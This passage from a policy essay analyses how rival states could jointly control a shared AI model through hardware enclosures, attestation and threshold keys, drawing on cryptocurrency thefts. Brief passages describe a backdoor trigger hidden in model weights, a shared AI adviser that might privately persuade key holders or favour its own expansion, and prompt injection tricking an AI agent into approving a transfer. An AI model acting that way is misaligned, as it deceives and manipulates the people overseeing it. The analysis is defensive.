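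The other principals must trust whoever designs the enclosure. If rival blocs each contribute a guarantee processor, as in the redundant design, they still have to protect the circuit that compares the two. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. A country outside both blocs could then trust the device as long as the blocs did not collude. A cheaper option is for each bloc to build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it has a strong incentive to make them hard to open. B, C, D and E would build the enclosures for A's machines. Aarne and Petrie would not extend this exchange to the guarantee processor, because a bloc could hide a flaw in the licensing mechanism and use it to restrict its rival's chips.

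Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate an extra 1–2% on the cost of their hardware in typical circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% with high-level political support. Using two processors would add roughly 10%, so it would need that political support. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that engineers could design and test one version of flexHEG in less than two years and then retrofit it to existing chips.

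Two years may be enough to build an enclosure, but persuading rival states to rely on it could take much longer. Mathematicians can prove some properties of a processor's logic, but Aarne and Petrie describe physical defence as a less established science. The evidence that an enclosure is secure is mostly that capable people have tried to open it and failed, and a state that found a way in would have good reason to keep it secret.

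### The state around the building

If A is a company, its government can seize the data centre, order the staff to cooperate and expel the inspectors. The other principals would know at once, but that alone wouldn't enable them to stop the machines.

If the enclosures hold and the approved program erases the weights unless it receives four new signatures every week, the state can use the AI for up to a week, within the limits the program sets. It has the same time to break into a machine that still contains the weights. The building holds thousands of identical devices, and the state can ruin most of them in the attempt, because breaking into one yields the whole model. Shorter approval periods leave less time for this but make more work for the key holders.

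The other principals must also switch off any automatic answers to restart requests. If their devices still respond to a valid attestation, a state that has extracted one chip's attestation key can request and receive the weights after the seizure. B and C might cut the connection as soon as they hear the news, but a state that planned the seizure would probably send the request first. Requiring a person's approval for the first restart after any loss of contact with the inspectors would close this gap, but it would delay recovery from ordinary power cuts.

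Secret cooperation between a government and the operator may be more dangerous. The government could have one server opened during routine maintenance, copy the weights and leave the project running. Nobody would then have a reason to use a kill switch or refuse a signature.

### The chip maker's root key

An attestation is convincing because the chip's maker has certified the chip's key. Shen and Qin explain that AMD's certificates, for example, all lead back to one root key. Whoever controls such a key could certify a chip that doesn't exist and then sign any statement in its name. Four key holders would see a valid certificate and the right fingerprint. The maker would only need a way to put its fake machine in contact with the key holders, which requires no vote and no visit to A's building.

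A government can pressure chip makers in its territory. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, so the United States, which would host half the machines in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", would also have legal power over the main suppliers of attestation. If the access structure gave it one founder's share of the key, its real power would be considerably greater than that share.

The principals could reduce their dependence on the root key by listing each chip's public key at the factory, under joint supervision, and refusing attestations from any unlisted chip. A certificate for an invented chip would then be useless. The maker could still forge attestations if it had kept a copy of a listed chip's private key, so the principals would also need to watch how the chips create their keys.

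A system can apply the threshold idea to hardware by requiring signatures from two chip makers, but the two checks may not be independent. Blackwell servers, for example, can already present one signed statement from the Intel processor and another from the Nvidia GPUs. TEE.fail showed that keys stolen from the main processor can help defeat the GPU's protection.

For a new guarantee processor, the principals could create the root key jointly, so that certifying a chip requires four of them. They would still have to ensure that the factory builds the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie propose locking manufacturing equipment to that design, stationing a representative of each major bloc on site, and having someone other than the manufacturer test the chips. Assigning finished devices to customers at random would prevent a buyer from collecting a compromised batch.

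Publishing the design doesn't remove all suspicion. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. If rival states had to justify each design choice to one another, such a weakness would be harder to hide. Five principals who can't agree on a manufacturer might find this more practical than looking for a neutral one.

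### Chips and models outside the lock

The controls on the project's chips no longer protect the model once somebody has readable weights, because older chips and consumer graphics cards run without a licence. Aarne and Petrie observe that Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically less powerful for AI than its data-centre chips. They would still exempt consumer cards, partly because few malicious actors could obtain the weights of a powerful model. That argument is sensible only while the weights stay secret. If they leak, a small cluster might be enough to run some copies of the model or fine-tune away its safeguards.

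For older data-centre chips, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and, where possible, retrofits. A few large companies own most of these chips, so the count could be fairly complete. But a government can make companies falsify their records, so the count would be least reliable where the principals most need it. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to look for uncounted chips by watching unexplained buildings and AI researchers who suddenly change their habits.

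A defector with enough computing power may not need the weights. A's staff helped to train the shared model, so they know the data, the methods and the mistakes to avoid. They could secretly train another one, probably for less than the first one cost, and better algorithms reduce that cost each year. Aarne and Petrie reply that the same improvements help those with the most computing power to stay ahead, so an agreement should govern the most advanced models of the time instead of trying to keep a fixed level of capability scarce forever. On this view, the four-vote lock on a model protects less as the model ages, and the principals have to keep control of the next training run.

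Distillation requires fewer resources than retraining from scratch. A developer asks an existing model many questions and trains a new model to imitate the answers. The new model may be weaker than the original, but A can collect the answers through its lawful access, without tampering with the enclave. A low cap on each principal's use would slow this down, but it would also restrict the ordinary work the principals built the AI to do.

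Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could secretly carry out a large training run together, so inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres. They suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast internal links but an external connection with only enough bandwidth for a model's answers, and too little for the data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code, but they would need physical access, which a defecting host would refuse.

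### Destroying the AI and using it

A host that can't read the weights can still cut off the power. Using the AI may require four votes, but one principal who controls the building can deny it to everyone. Better enclosures don't prevent this, and a tamper-responding enclosure makes destruction easier, since anyone who drills into it may permanently ruin the chip.

The principals can limit the damage by keeping encrypted copies of the weights in several countries, so that A can no longer destroy the model. The copies are useless without the key, so storing them does not let a thief or any single principal run the model. The principals also need chips elsewhere to run the surviving copies.

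Spreading the chips also gives attackers more targets. If the model runs in five countries, no single host can stop it, but all five have machines that hold readable weights. An attacker needs to break only one enclosure, and can choose the least protected site. The principals could instead run the model in two places and keep the other sites ready but without the key. This leaves fewer targets and still allows them to recover.

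A kill switch, like those in Forethought's proposal, deliberately gives each holder the power of denial. It makes a seizure worthless only if it reaches every usable copy. If A has already copied the weights to an unregistered site, E's switch destroys the machines that E can still influence and leaves A with the only working AI. The principals should therefore check whether the weights have been copied elsewhere before they use a kill switch, though they may not have time.

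The threat of destroying the AI may deter a thief, who wants it intact, but not a principal that would rather have no AI than be outvoted. A switch that destroys the AI gives that principal an easy way to get what it wants.

### When breaking the agreement pays

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of when a state would keep an agreement that it is able to break. Two states or blocs each get a value of 1 from cooperating. If one defects, a race begins. Winning it is worth U(W), while losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI. P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and P(W|D) is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. Defection does not pay as long as

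U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

If U(W) = 1.5 and P(doom) = 0.1, the first two factors multiply to 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, so a state should defect only if its chance of winning exceeds 1/1.35, or about 0.74. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would usually keep its chance of winning below that.

They support the 10% with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. Their figure is higher because a race without coordination should be riskier and because it also counts lesser catastrophes. The value of 1.5 for winning, U(W), has less support. It is a compromise between states content with what they have, for which U(W) is near 1, and states that value resources in proportion to quantity, for which Aarne and Petrie put it between 2 and 10. At U(W) = 2, the limit falls to 0.56.

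The owners of a shared AI could easily be in the less comfortable range. If A owns a fifth of the AI and values it in proportion to the share it controls, sole control is worth five times as much to A as its share, and the limit is 1/(5 × 0.9), or 0.22. A state with 52%, like the United States in Forethought's design, has a limit of 0.58. Three principals with 60% between them have a limit of 0.67. This is slightly above the 0.6 that follows from the core, because the core calculation left out the risk of catastrophe. By this measure, a small owner who hosts the machines is riskier than a large one, because it has more to gain relative to its share.

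Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe also makes the agreement look safer than it is. Aarne and Petrie concede that most states would rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by an AI. If losing is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit in their main example drops from 0.74 to 0.68. The perceived risk matters more than the real one, so a leader who thinks P(doom) is close to zero will see much less reason to cooperate, whatever the median researcher believes.

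They write that cooperation is stable, however likely the defector is to win, if P(doom) is greater than 1/U(W), but setting P(W|D) to 1 in their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is a third, not two thirds, so the agreement is more stable than they claim; when U(W) is 5, it is 80%, not 20%, so the agreement is far less stable. Even the corrected threshold is doubtful because, as they acknowledge, a defector that was certain to win could slow down and take precautions.

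The model also helps compare agreements based on pure verification with those based on enforced rules. Under pure verification, chips report what they do but nothing blocks forbidden work. If A cheats and the others notice, they can abandon the limits the same day, which keeps A's chance of winning near one half. Under enforced rules, the chips themselves block forbidden work. If A secretly bypasses the controls on its own chips, everyone else's stay locked while A gains a lead. A firmware flaw could unlock a huge number of A's chips at once. Aarne and Petrie therefore think verification would probably be more stable, unless a violation lasting only hours could be decisive, which they did not find plausible in 2025.

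Under verification, every side keeps a large stock of unrestricted chips that it can turn to forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapses. Verification also suits a shared AI less well than a treaty between separate AI programmes, because if A takes the only working copy of the weights, B and C can't respond by resuming a project of their own unless they have kept the chips and staff for one.

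When the rules are enforced, the damage from a one-sided break depends on who can release the remaining chips. B, C, D and E can sign new firmware together and free their machines without A under the four-vote rule, but not under the rule "A and three of the other four".

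## Collusion, bribery and deception of key holders

Any four of the five key holders can open the encrypted weights, whether or not anybody has voted. They could do it in private by sending their partial decryptions to a machine in B's capital, where a spare encrypted copy is already stored in case A destroys the model. E would receive no message, and nothing would change on A's machines. Cryptography can't prevent this, because a lawful opening by four principals uses the same calculation.

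An attacker can reach four in several ways, and a higher quota helps against only some of them.

| Route to four | What the key holders know | Effect of raising the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | All of them know the plan | One more party has to gain from it |
| Bribery or coercion | Each knows about her own deal and perhaps no other | The attacker has to pay or threaten one more person |
| Shares that were never independent | Possibly nothing, because one organisation can use several shares | None, if the same organisation can use the extra share |
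| Deception | They think they are approving something else | Little, if they all rely on the same screen |

The best evidence comes from cryptocurrency, where quorums of signers guard large sums and losses are hard to hide. The sample is skewed because quorums that work well do not make the news. Investigators have blamed intruders for the thefts described below, and none has reported that a quorum of signers conspired.

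### Five keys within one company's reach

The company Sky Mavis built the Ronin blockchain for its online game, Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge", and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of the nine validators, the computers that check transactions. According to Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022), a thief took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, on 23 March 2022. Fortune (2023) puts the loss at $625 million.

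Sky Mavis ran four of the validators, one short of the five signatures required. The thief got into its systems by phishing an employee. The fifth signature belonged to the Axie DAO, a separate decentralised autonomous organisation (a group whose members vote on a blockchain). In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the DAO had allowed Sky Mavis to sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission, so the thief could obtain all five signatures through Sky Mavis's systems.

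Sky Mavis had no proper system for monitoring large withdrawals. It discovered the theft six days later, after a user was unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*.

The written rule required five of nine signatures, but compromising one organisation was enough to get them. Fortune (2022) reported that Sky Mavis then promised to require eight of nine, which would have left the thief three short. Ronin also planned to have 21 validators within months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if different organisations run them on different systems, and even that may not be enough. White's *Chainflip loses $12 million to apparent key compromise* describes a theft from a protocol whose signing key needs 100 of 150 validators and changes every three days. Chainflip said it had found out how the key was exposed but had not published the details.

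The five principals could easily repeat Ronin's mistake. E's key holder might let A's technicians operate her signing device during a busy month of training and forget to take it back. The principals should list everyone who could produce a signature with each key, including contractors and equipment suppliers, and work out how few organisations could together produce four. Any permission to sign for somebody else should expire automatically.

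### Valid signatures on the wrong message

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, lost about $1.5 billion on or about 21 February 2025. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blames a group of North Korean hackers that it calls TraderTraitor. The money was in a multi-signature wallet that needed at least three signers, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*. The hackers got those signatures without stealing anyone's key:

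1. They broke into the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, the service through which Bybit's signers viewed and approved transfers. TechTarget (2025) quotes Safe's own statement on this.
2. On 19 February, somebody replaced a script on Safe's website with one aimed specifically at Bybit's wallet. The Hacker News (2025) reports that it was designed to wait for Bybit's next transaction.
3. Two days later, the signers opened what looked like an ordinary transfer. The altered page hid from them what they were really signing.
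4. Each signer also had a hardware device that could display the transaction. They approved it without checking the full details there, according to Communications of the ACM.

Five signers would probably have done no better than three if all five had trusted the same page. Each principal therefore needs its own software, from a supplier the others do not use, to show its key holder what she is about to sign.

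In 2026, attackers stole a smaller sum from Drift, a trading platform with a security council of five, any two of whom could take administrative control. TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026) describes months of preparation, including face-to-face meetings between Drift's employees and people working for North Korea. Transactions on Drift's blockchain normally expire after about 90 seconds, but a feature intended for offline signing lets them stay valid indefinitely. In late March the attackers used this feature to collect signatures on transactions that looked routine. BlockSec (2026) says two of the five council members signed. On 1 April the attackers used the signatures to drain about $285 million in 12 minutes.

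Drift had also just moved to a council configuration in which approved actions took effect immediately. With a delay of even one day, somebody might have noticed the takeover and cancelled it. For a shared AI, every approval should state when it takes effect and when it expires, and all five principals should receive a copy before it takes effect. Urgent shutdowns would need an exception.

On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance. Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026) calls it probably the biggest cryptocurrency theft in history. According to the company's incident report, summarised in The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026), the attackers posed as company executives in a fake recruitment process and persuaded an employee to download an infected coding test. From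 his computer they used an internal AI tool to take over two engineers' devices, one of which had permission to install software near the signing system.

That system checks withdrawals against the company's policies and signs them automatically. According to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack* (2026), TRM Labs concluded that the system itself had signed the thieves' transactions. The thieves took most of the money in about 20 minutes.

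Binance's case shows the risk of automatic signing, which the principals would need for renewing chip licences and might want for restarting enclaves. If all five signing machines accept requests from one program on A's premises, whoever controls that program can collect five valid signatures without having access to any of the keys. Each principal's machine has to apply its own limits, such as a maximum number of chips, and get its information from its own sources.

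Some signatures are also far more dangerous than others. Donnelly (2026) explains in *How the Biggest Theft in History Happened* that the thieves obtained a signature from Binance's largest Ethereum wallet on a note placing the wallet under their program's control. The note had to carry the wallet's next transaction number, which kept changing, so they obtained 50 signed copies with consecutive numbers, one of which matched. They could then empty the wallet without any more signatures, and even changing its keys would not have cancelled the note. The equivalent for a shared AI is a signature that authorizes a change to the list of approvers or the installation of new firmware, so no machine should sign such a message automatically.

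### Signing a model that nobody can read

Bybit's signers could at least have read the true transaction on their devices, whereas the key holders for a shared AI sign a hash of a file of billions of numbers, and no screen can show how the model will behave.

Each principal can easily check the fingerprint against its own copy of the file, or have a program in an enclave do so. But a correct fingerprint doesn't reveal whether somebody trained version 8 to obey A when it sees a secret phrase. All five might test the model for months without trying that phrase.

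Honest testers can also get misleading results. In another theft in April 2026, hackers took $292 million from KelpDAO, whose bridge relied on one verifier to confirm transactions on another blockchain. TRM Labs found that the hackers had tampered with two of the computers supplying the verifier's data and flooded the others with traffic until the verifier switched to the corrupted ones. The verifier then approved a transaction that had never happened. Similarly, if four principals test version 8 through a connection that A runs, A could use the well-behaved version 7 to answer their questions. Each team should choose its own questions and test inside an enclave that attests to the fingerprint of the weights it has loaded.

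For a training run, the key holders can ask independent teams to rebuild the training code from its source and check a sample of the data. They could also repeat a short, randomly chosen part of the run and compare the resulting weights, although small numerical differences between machines make an exact match difficult. These checks would catch a substituted file more reliably than a subtle flaw that every reviewer has missed. The principals may therefore want to approve a new model first for limited use, where a mistake does less harm, and keep the previous version available.

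### Buying votes and renting keys

A key holder usually has much less at stake than the principal she acts for. E's share of the AI may be worth billions to E, but the official who keeps E's key earns a salary, so a bribe only has to be large by her standards.

Nested splits can make bribery harder. If each principal divides its own share among three officials, any two of whom can use it, A has to corrupt two people in each of three other governments instead of one. Each principal's officials should not all work in the same building, where one threat could reach all of them.

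Feldman's verifiable secret sharing lets key holders detect a false share, but it also helps a briber. If D's official offers to sell a share, anyone can check it against the published values before paying. Someone who coerces an official into handing over a share can use the same check to detect a false one.

An ordinary bribe requires trust, because the buyer may take the signature and not pay, or the seller may take the money and go to the police. A "Dark DAO" would remove much of this difficulty. *DAO Decentralization* (2023), by Ari Juels and colleagues, quotes the original definition, "a decentralized cartel that buys on-chain votes opaquely", and presents a prototype that buys votes in DAOs on Ethereum. The prototype runs on a blockchain that uses Intel enclaves to keep its data confidential, and a seller gets paid if and only if she votes as directed.

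The technique behind it is key encumbrance, which puts a key under the control of a program that limits how even its owner can use it. Suppose B's official creates her signing key inside an enclave. The program lets her sign most messages as usual, but it also lets a paying customer obtain her signature on one message in March without her revealing the key. Her public key looks like any other, and her ordinary signatures verify correctly, so B's government has no reason to suspect anything.

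In 2023, Kelkar, Juels, Buterin and colleagues proposed a countermeasure called a proof of "complete knowledge". It shows that a person can use a secret without restriction, whereas an ordinary proof shows only that they can use it in some way. One version relies on an enclave to confirm this. The other requires so much computation with the secret in so little time that the prover has to use specialised Bitcoin-mining chips, which cannot enforce a rental agreement.

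Such a proof would be less suitable for the principals than for a DAO. An official with unrestricted access to a key can copy it or hand it over under threat, so the principals might prefer to seal keys inside devices that number everything they sign. They could instead require each sealed device to attest that it runs an agreed signing program with no rental clause, provided that they trust the device's maker. Neither precaution stops a willing seller from signing one message for cash. Under a k-of-n rule, the buyer doesn't need exclusive control of the key, because the seller can't later cancel a signature that already counts.

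*DAO Decentralization* also argues that a bribery scheme must be larger to succeed against a more decentralised DAO. Five key holders are a far more centralised group, and a buyer can approach them one at a time. Secret marketplaces therefore matter less here than in a project with many small voting shareholders, such as the later investors in Forethought's design.

### Making collusion leave evidence

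If the principals can't prevent four key holders from colluding, they can try to make collusion risky. Several cryptographic tools produce evidence of different kinds of misconduct, but most fail against a full quorum.

Goyal, Song and Srinivasan introduced traceable secret sharing in 2021. They considered a buyer who advertises for shares and promises sellers that no court will ever be able to prove what they did. Under their scheme, anyone who sells a share risks leaving evidence against themselves, but the shares are much longer, growing with the square of the key's length.

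Boneh, Partap and Rotem made tracing more practical in 2024. In their scenario, a group of key holders too small to meet the quota sells a sealed program containing its shares. The program returns the key to anyone who supplies the missing shares. An investigator can identify the sellers by feeding the program test values and watching how its answers change.

The toy key from Shamir's scheme shows why this works. Suppose that A, B and C sell such a program and D gets hold of it. She enters her real share, 41, and the program returns the key, 42. When she enters 42 instead, it returns 41, so raising her share by one lowers the answer by one. If the sellers had been A, B and E, the answer would have risen by 34. It would have risen by 5 for A, C and E, and by 15 for B, C and E. Each of the four possible trios gives D's share a different multiplier, so the change in the answer identifies the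 sellers.

In the real scheme the points on the curve are random and secret, which makes a share twice as long as the key. The investigator also has to obtain a working copy of the program. The main limitation is that the method assumes fewer sellers than the quota. Four sellers could calculate the key and sell the number 42, which can't be traced to them because it is the same whoever sells it. Tracing can therefore discourage the first three from offering their shares, but it can't identify a group that already has enough shares to calculate the key.

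Secret sharing with snitching, which Dziembowski and colleagues published in 2024, addresses collusion by a complete quorum. Anyone who takes part in an unauthorised reconstruction risks giving another participant proof of it. That participant could publish the proof and, for example, trigger a financial penalty on a blockchain. The scheme also covers attempts to learn only part of the secret, and attempts in which participants use secure multi-party computation to hide their shares from one another.

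The scheme depends on some calculations, such as computing an enormous number of hashes, being easy on one machine but impractical for several parties to perform jointly without trusting one another. Whoever performs the calculation on their own machine sees enough to betray the others. Four states that trust each other could guard that machine together and destroy it afterwards, and a fine would not deter them much. The scheme seems better suited to companies or individual officials, who have reason to fear both the fine and each other.

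Multi-signatures, which name their signers, need fewer assumptions, namely that the machines refuse to act without one and that E can see the record. But they do not show why the signers approved. Bybit's signers would have looked the same as conspirators, and a bribed official could claim that a false screen had fooled her. To make that claim less believable, each device could keep a signed record of what it displayed, and the principals could require every key holder to write down which checks she made before signing.

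A watermark helps after a model has leaked. Bakr, Ambreth and Lukas (2026), in *Collaborative Threshold Watermarking*, designed one for federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model on their own data and a server combines their updates. It works as follows:

1. The parties share a secret list of random numbers, one for each weight, using Shamir's scheme.
2. During training, each party adds a small contribution based on its share. Together the contributions push every weight slightly in the direction that the secret list indicates.
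3. To test a suspect model, enough parties each compare its weights with their own shares. They combine the results with Shamir's multipliers, so nobody has to rebuild the list.
4. If the match is much closer than chance would produce, the model came from their project. The chosen cut-off would wrongly accuse about three unrelated models in 100,000.

Bakr and colleagues tested it on small image classifiers with 4 to 128 parties. When each party added a separate watermark, the marks became undetectable with 16 or more parties, but the shared watermark remained detectable with 128. It also survived removing up to 90% of the weights, rounding the weights to four bits, and retraining on up to 20% of the original data.

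They assume that every party follows the protocol during training, that a thief lacks the data to train a good model from scratch, and that investigators can read the suspect's weights. The last assumption is a serious problem if A runs a stolen copy in a secret building. Distilling the model would probably also remove the mark, because the distilled copy has new weights.

The quota for checking a watermark should be lower than the quota for opening the model. If checking the watermark takes four parties and A and B leak the model, the remaining three can't prove its origin. With a quota of three, C, D and E can test it, and A and B can't reconstruct the mark to remove it. But if three principals leak the model, they can reconstruct the mark and the other two can't check it. A dishonest group of three or more can't be exposed under any quota among five principals. A watermark is therefore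 evidence against a single insider, or A and one ally, but not against a winning coalition. It also doesn't identify the leaker, because it marks the whole group's model.

### When the winners can't be punished

This evidence is useful only if somebody can act on it. A coalition that gains decisive power from the AI may be able to ignore courts, fines and other states, which suggests that traceability deters only the least dangerous thieves.

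A simple calculation shows how far this objection goes. Suppose that D holds a fifth of the AI, worth 0.2, and that A offers D a quarter of it for joining a seizure with B and C. The seizure succeeds with probability p, and then nobody can punish D. If it fails, D loses its share and pays a penalty F. D gains by joining if

0.25p − (1 − p)F > 0.2.

With an 80% chance of success, D gains nothing by joining, even without a penalty. At 90%, a penalty of 0.25, slightly more than D's whole share, is enough to deter it. At 99%, the penalty has to be 4.75, nearly five times the value of the entire AI. No penalty is enough when success is certain, so the objection holds in that case, but punishment can deter D when there is a modest chance of failure.

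D should also doubt A's promise. Once A controls a decisive AI, it has little reason to give D a quarter. The other three could exclude D as easily as the four excluded E, perhaps by copying the weights to machines that D can't reach. Publishing the conspirators' names early might split them, because each would have to decide whether to stay in the plot or be the first to leave.

The thefts suggest that early action requires someone outside the thieves' control who can still disable what they took. Partners and issuers of digital dollars froze almost half of the money stolen from Binance, according to The Block. TRM Labs reports that a security council on another blockchain was able to freeze about $75 million of KelpDAO's losses because the thieves had left the money there. Most of the rest was soon out of reach.

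Nobody can freeze copied weights, but the other principals may be able to refuse to license the chips that would run them. This works only if A has no unlicensed chips and the conspirators lack the signatures to issue licences. If four conspirators can both open the model and license the chips, they can run it immediately. To prevent this, the principals could give an independent body a veto over licences in the first weeks after any unannounced opening of the weights, although that body would need a reliable way to learn that the weights had been opened.

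### Advice from the AI under vote

Key holders will probably ask an AI for help deciding what to sign, and the most capable adviser may be the AI they govern. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI had out-persuaded champion debaters and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Giving to charity is very different from releasing a dangerous model, and officials with expert staff may be harder to persuade. Still, the results are a reason not to rely on individual key holders to resist persuasion.

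If all five consult the same model, their votes are no longer independent, even though nobody has shared a key. A could add an instruction to the model's prompt, or the model could have learned to favour its own expansion. In either case, it might give each key holder a different private argument for signing. The principals could require the shared AI to send any advice on a pending vote to all five in identical written form. Each could then ask its own staff, and a model from another developer, to check the advice for errors.

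Letting an AI agent hold the key would be worse. CryptoPotato's *Crypto Hacks Drain $1.1B in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that in May hackers tricked an AI agent into approving a transfer of about $216,000 through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the AI reads. If five agents built on one model held the five keys, a single hidden instruction might get all five to sign.

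## Lost keys, deadlock and the choice of threshold

Raising the quota lowers the risk of capture, in which an attacker obtains enough shares to use the key. It also raises the risk of lockout, in which too few shares survive for anyone to use the key. Under the four-vote rule, losing two of the five shares causes lockout.

### What each extra signature costs

Suppose that over a year each key holder has a 10% chance of being compromised by an attacker and a 10% chance of losing her share. Assume also that all these events are independent and that nobody replaces a lost share. The percentages are illustrative, not estimates.

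| Quota | Capture | Lockout | Capture if one event has a 1% chance of compromising all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.86% | 1.85% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.046% | 8.1% | 1.05% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% | 1.00% |

With a quota of four, the attacker needs at least four of the five key holders. There are five ways to get exactly four, with a total probability of 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 = 0.00045. The chance of getting all five is 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, so the risk of capture is 0.00046, or 0.046%. Lockout happens if at least two key holders lose their shares. The chance that nobody does is 0.9⁵ = 0.59049, and the chance that exactly one does is 5 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.32805, so the risk of lockout is the remaining 0.08146, or 8.1%.

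Raising the threshold from three signatures to four reduces capture risk by 0.81 percentage points but increases lockout risk by 7.29 points, so it is worthwhile only if capture would be at least nine times as bad as lockout. Principals who fear a permanent seizure of power may well consider it that bad. Raising the threshold from four to five is worthwhile only if capture would be at least 729 times as bad as lockout.

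An attacker who cannot reach four key holders may still delete the shares of those they do reach. Each key holder then has a 19% chance of being unavailable, whether because of the attack or otherwise, and there is a 24% chance that at least two of the five are.

In the last column of the table, compromises are no longer fully independent. There is a 1% chance that one event compromises everybody, such as a hidden flaw in a signing device that all five use. With a quota of four, the chance of capture becomes 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00046, or 1.05%. Requiring a fifth signature would lower that only to 1.00%, but would raise the chance of lockout from 8.1% to 41%. Halving the chance of the shared failure instead would lower the chance of capture to 0.55%. Once the quota is reasonably high, the principals gain more from using different devices, suppliers and buildings than from adding a signature. Ronin's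 validators and Bybit's signers both failed through a shared weakness.

*The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (2025) makes the same criticism of simple models of blockchain councils, whose members might collude, give in to the same threat or be compromised by the same hack. It argues that bringing in members from outside the main organisation helps but is "still far from perfect".

### An election that nobody could count

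In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) held an online election for three directors and four officers using Helios, an open-source system that keeps ballots encrypted. Three trustees each held a key, and decrypting the result required all three keys. In a statement quoted in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025), the association said this ensured that no two trustees could collude to decide the outcome or read individual votes.

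After a month of voting, one trustee, Moti Yung, had lost his key, so nobody could decrypt the result. The association held the election again from 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and a decryption threshold of two out of three trustees. Yung resigned as a trustee and Michel Abdalla replaced him, according to NDTV's *World's Top Crypto Experts Lose 'Key' To Their Own Election*. *WTF*, from heise online, adds that trustees would also have to follow a defined procedure for handling their keys.

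With the 10% risks used above, this change cuts lockout from 27% to 2.8% but raises capture from 0.1% to 2.8%. It also abandons the original aim, since any two trustees can now decrypt the votes. A reader of Schneier's blog suggested requiring three of five trustees instead. Two colluding trustees still could not decrypt the votes, and the election would survive two lost keys. Adding key holders is usually better than lowering the quota, if the organisation can find more trustworthy, independent people.

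The old rule was attractive in practice because each trustee could make her own key without anyone dealing out shares. Speakers on the Security Cryptography Whatever podcast episode *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025) said that Helios did not yet support smaller quotas, though they believed modified versions did. They also warned that generating a threshold key without a dealer can take several rounds of messages and fail partway. A threshold scheme therefore makes a lost key less serious, but its setup can go wrong in more ways.

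The association recovered in a month because its members could vote again. If the five principals lose the key to their model's weights, they will have to train the model again.

### The key at the root of the internet

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numeric addresses that computers use. DNSSEC adds digital signatures so that nobody can forge the answers. These signatures all depend on a single root key, which is kept inside hardware security modules that can use the key without releasing it. The modules are stored in guarded safes. Four times a year, staff and outside volunteers called trusted community representatives meet for a ceremony in which they use the key. By February 2020, after about ten years, they were about to hold the 40th ceremony.

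The day before that ceremony, routine maintenance revealed a fault that blocked access to one of the safes in El Segundo, California. IANA, which manages the root of the domain name system, said in *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) that the fault did not endanger the contents. A locksmith spent two full working days drilling out the lock, according to The Register (2020). In *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (2020), Kim Davies, who heads IANA, announced that the ceremony would take place about three days after its original time.

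The ceremony would have failed even if every key holder had been present with a working key. The delay did little harm because each ceremony normally produces signatures for the next three months. IANA also had a complete replica of the facility in Virginia, which Davies (2020) mentions in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* as a possible alternative. Five principals who keep all their signing equipment in A's building would have no second site and no extra time to fix the problem.

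The pandemic then kept people from travelling to the next ceremony. Murphy (2020), in *Coronavirus could cause “high risk of widespread outages”, ICANN says*, reports that the board of ICANN, the organisation responsible for IANA, feared outages from July if too few people could meet. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020) reports that, to avoid this, four community representatives sent in their safe deposit box keys and staff stood in for them. The ceremony also produced enough signatures for nine months instead of three.

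Both measures were sensible for ICANN, but the five principals would need to be more careful. If the officials of D and E sent their signing devices to A's staff during a travel ban, A would control three votes and need only one ally. If four principals signed nine months of approvals in advance, B and C could no longer stop the AI by refusing the next approval. The principals should decide before an emergency who may stand in for an absent key holder, and A's employees should not be eligible.

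### Councils that can overrule a blockchain

A rollup is a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on a larger blockchain such as Ethereum. Its software is meant to reject false results but may contain bugs, so a rollup may have a security council whose members can jointly replace the software. L2BEAT, which rates rollups, sets conditions for these councils in "Stage 1", the middle of its three grades. Base's *Security Council* lists the conditions as at least eight members, approval from at least 75% of them, and enough members from outside the main operator to block a decision. With eight members, six must sign and any three can block, so at least three must be outsiders.

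With the same 10% risks, a quota of six out of eight gives a capture risk of 0.002% and a lockout risk of 3.8%, both lower than with four out of five. Forethought's rule, which requires six of nine founders to decrypt the weights, reduces the lockout risk further to 0.83%, with a capture risk of 0.006%. These gains depend on the extra members being independent.

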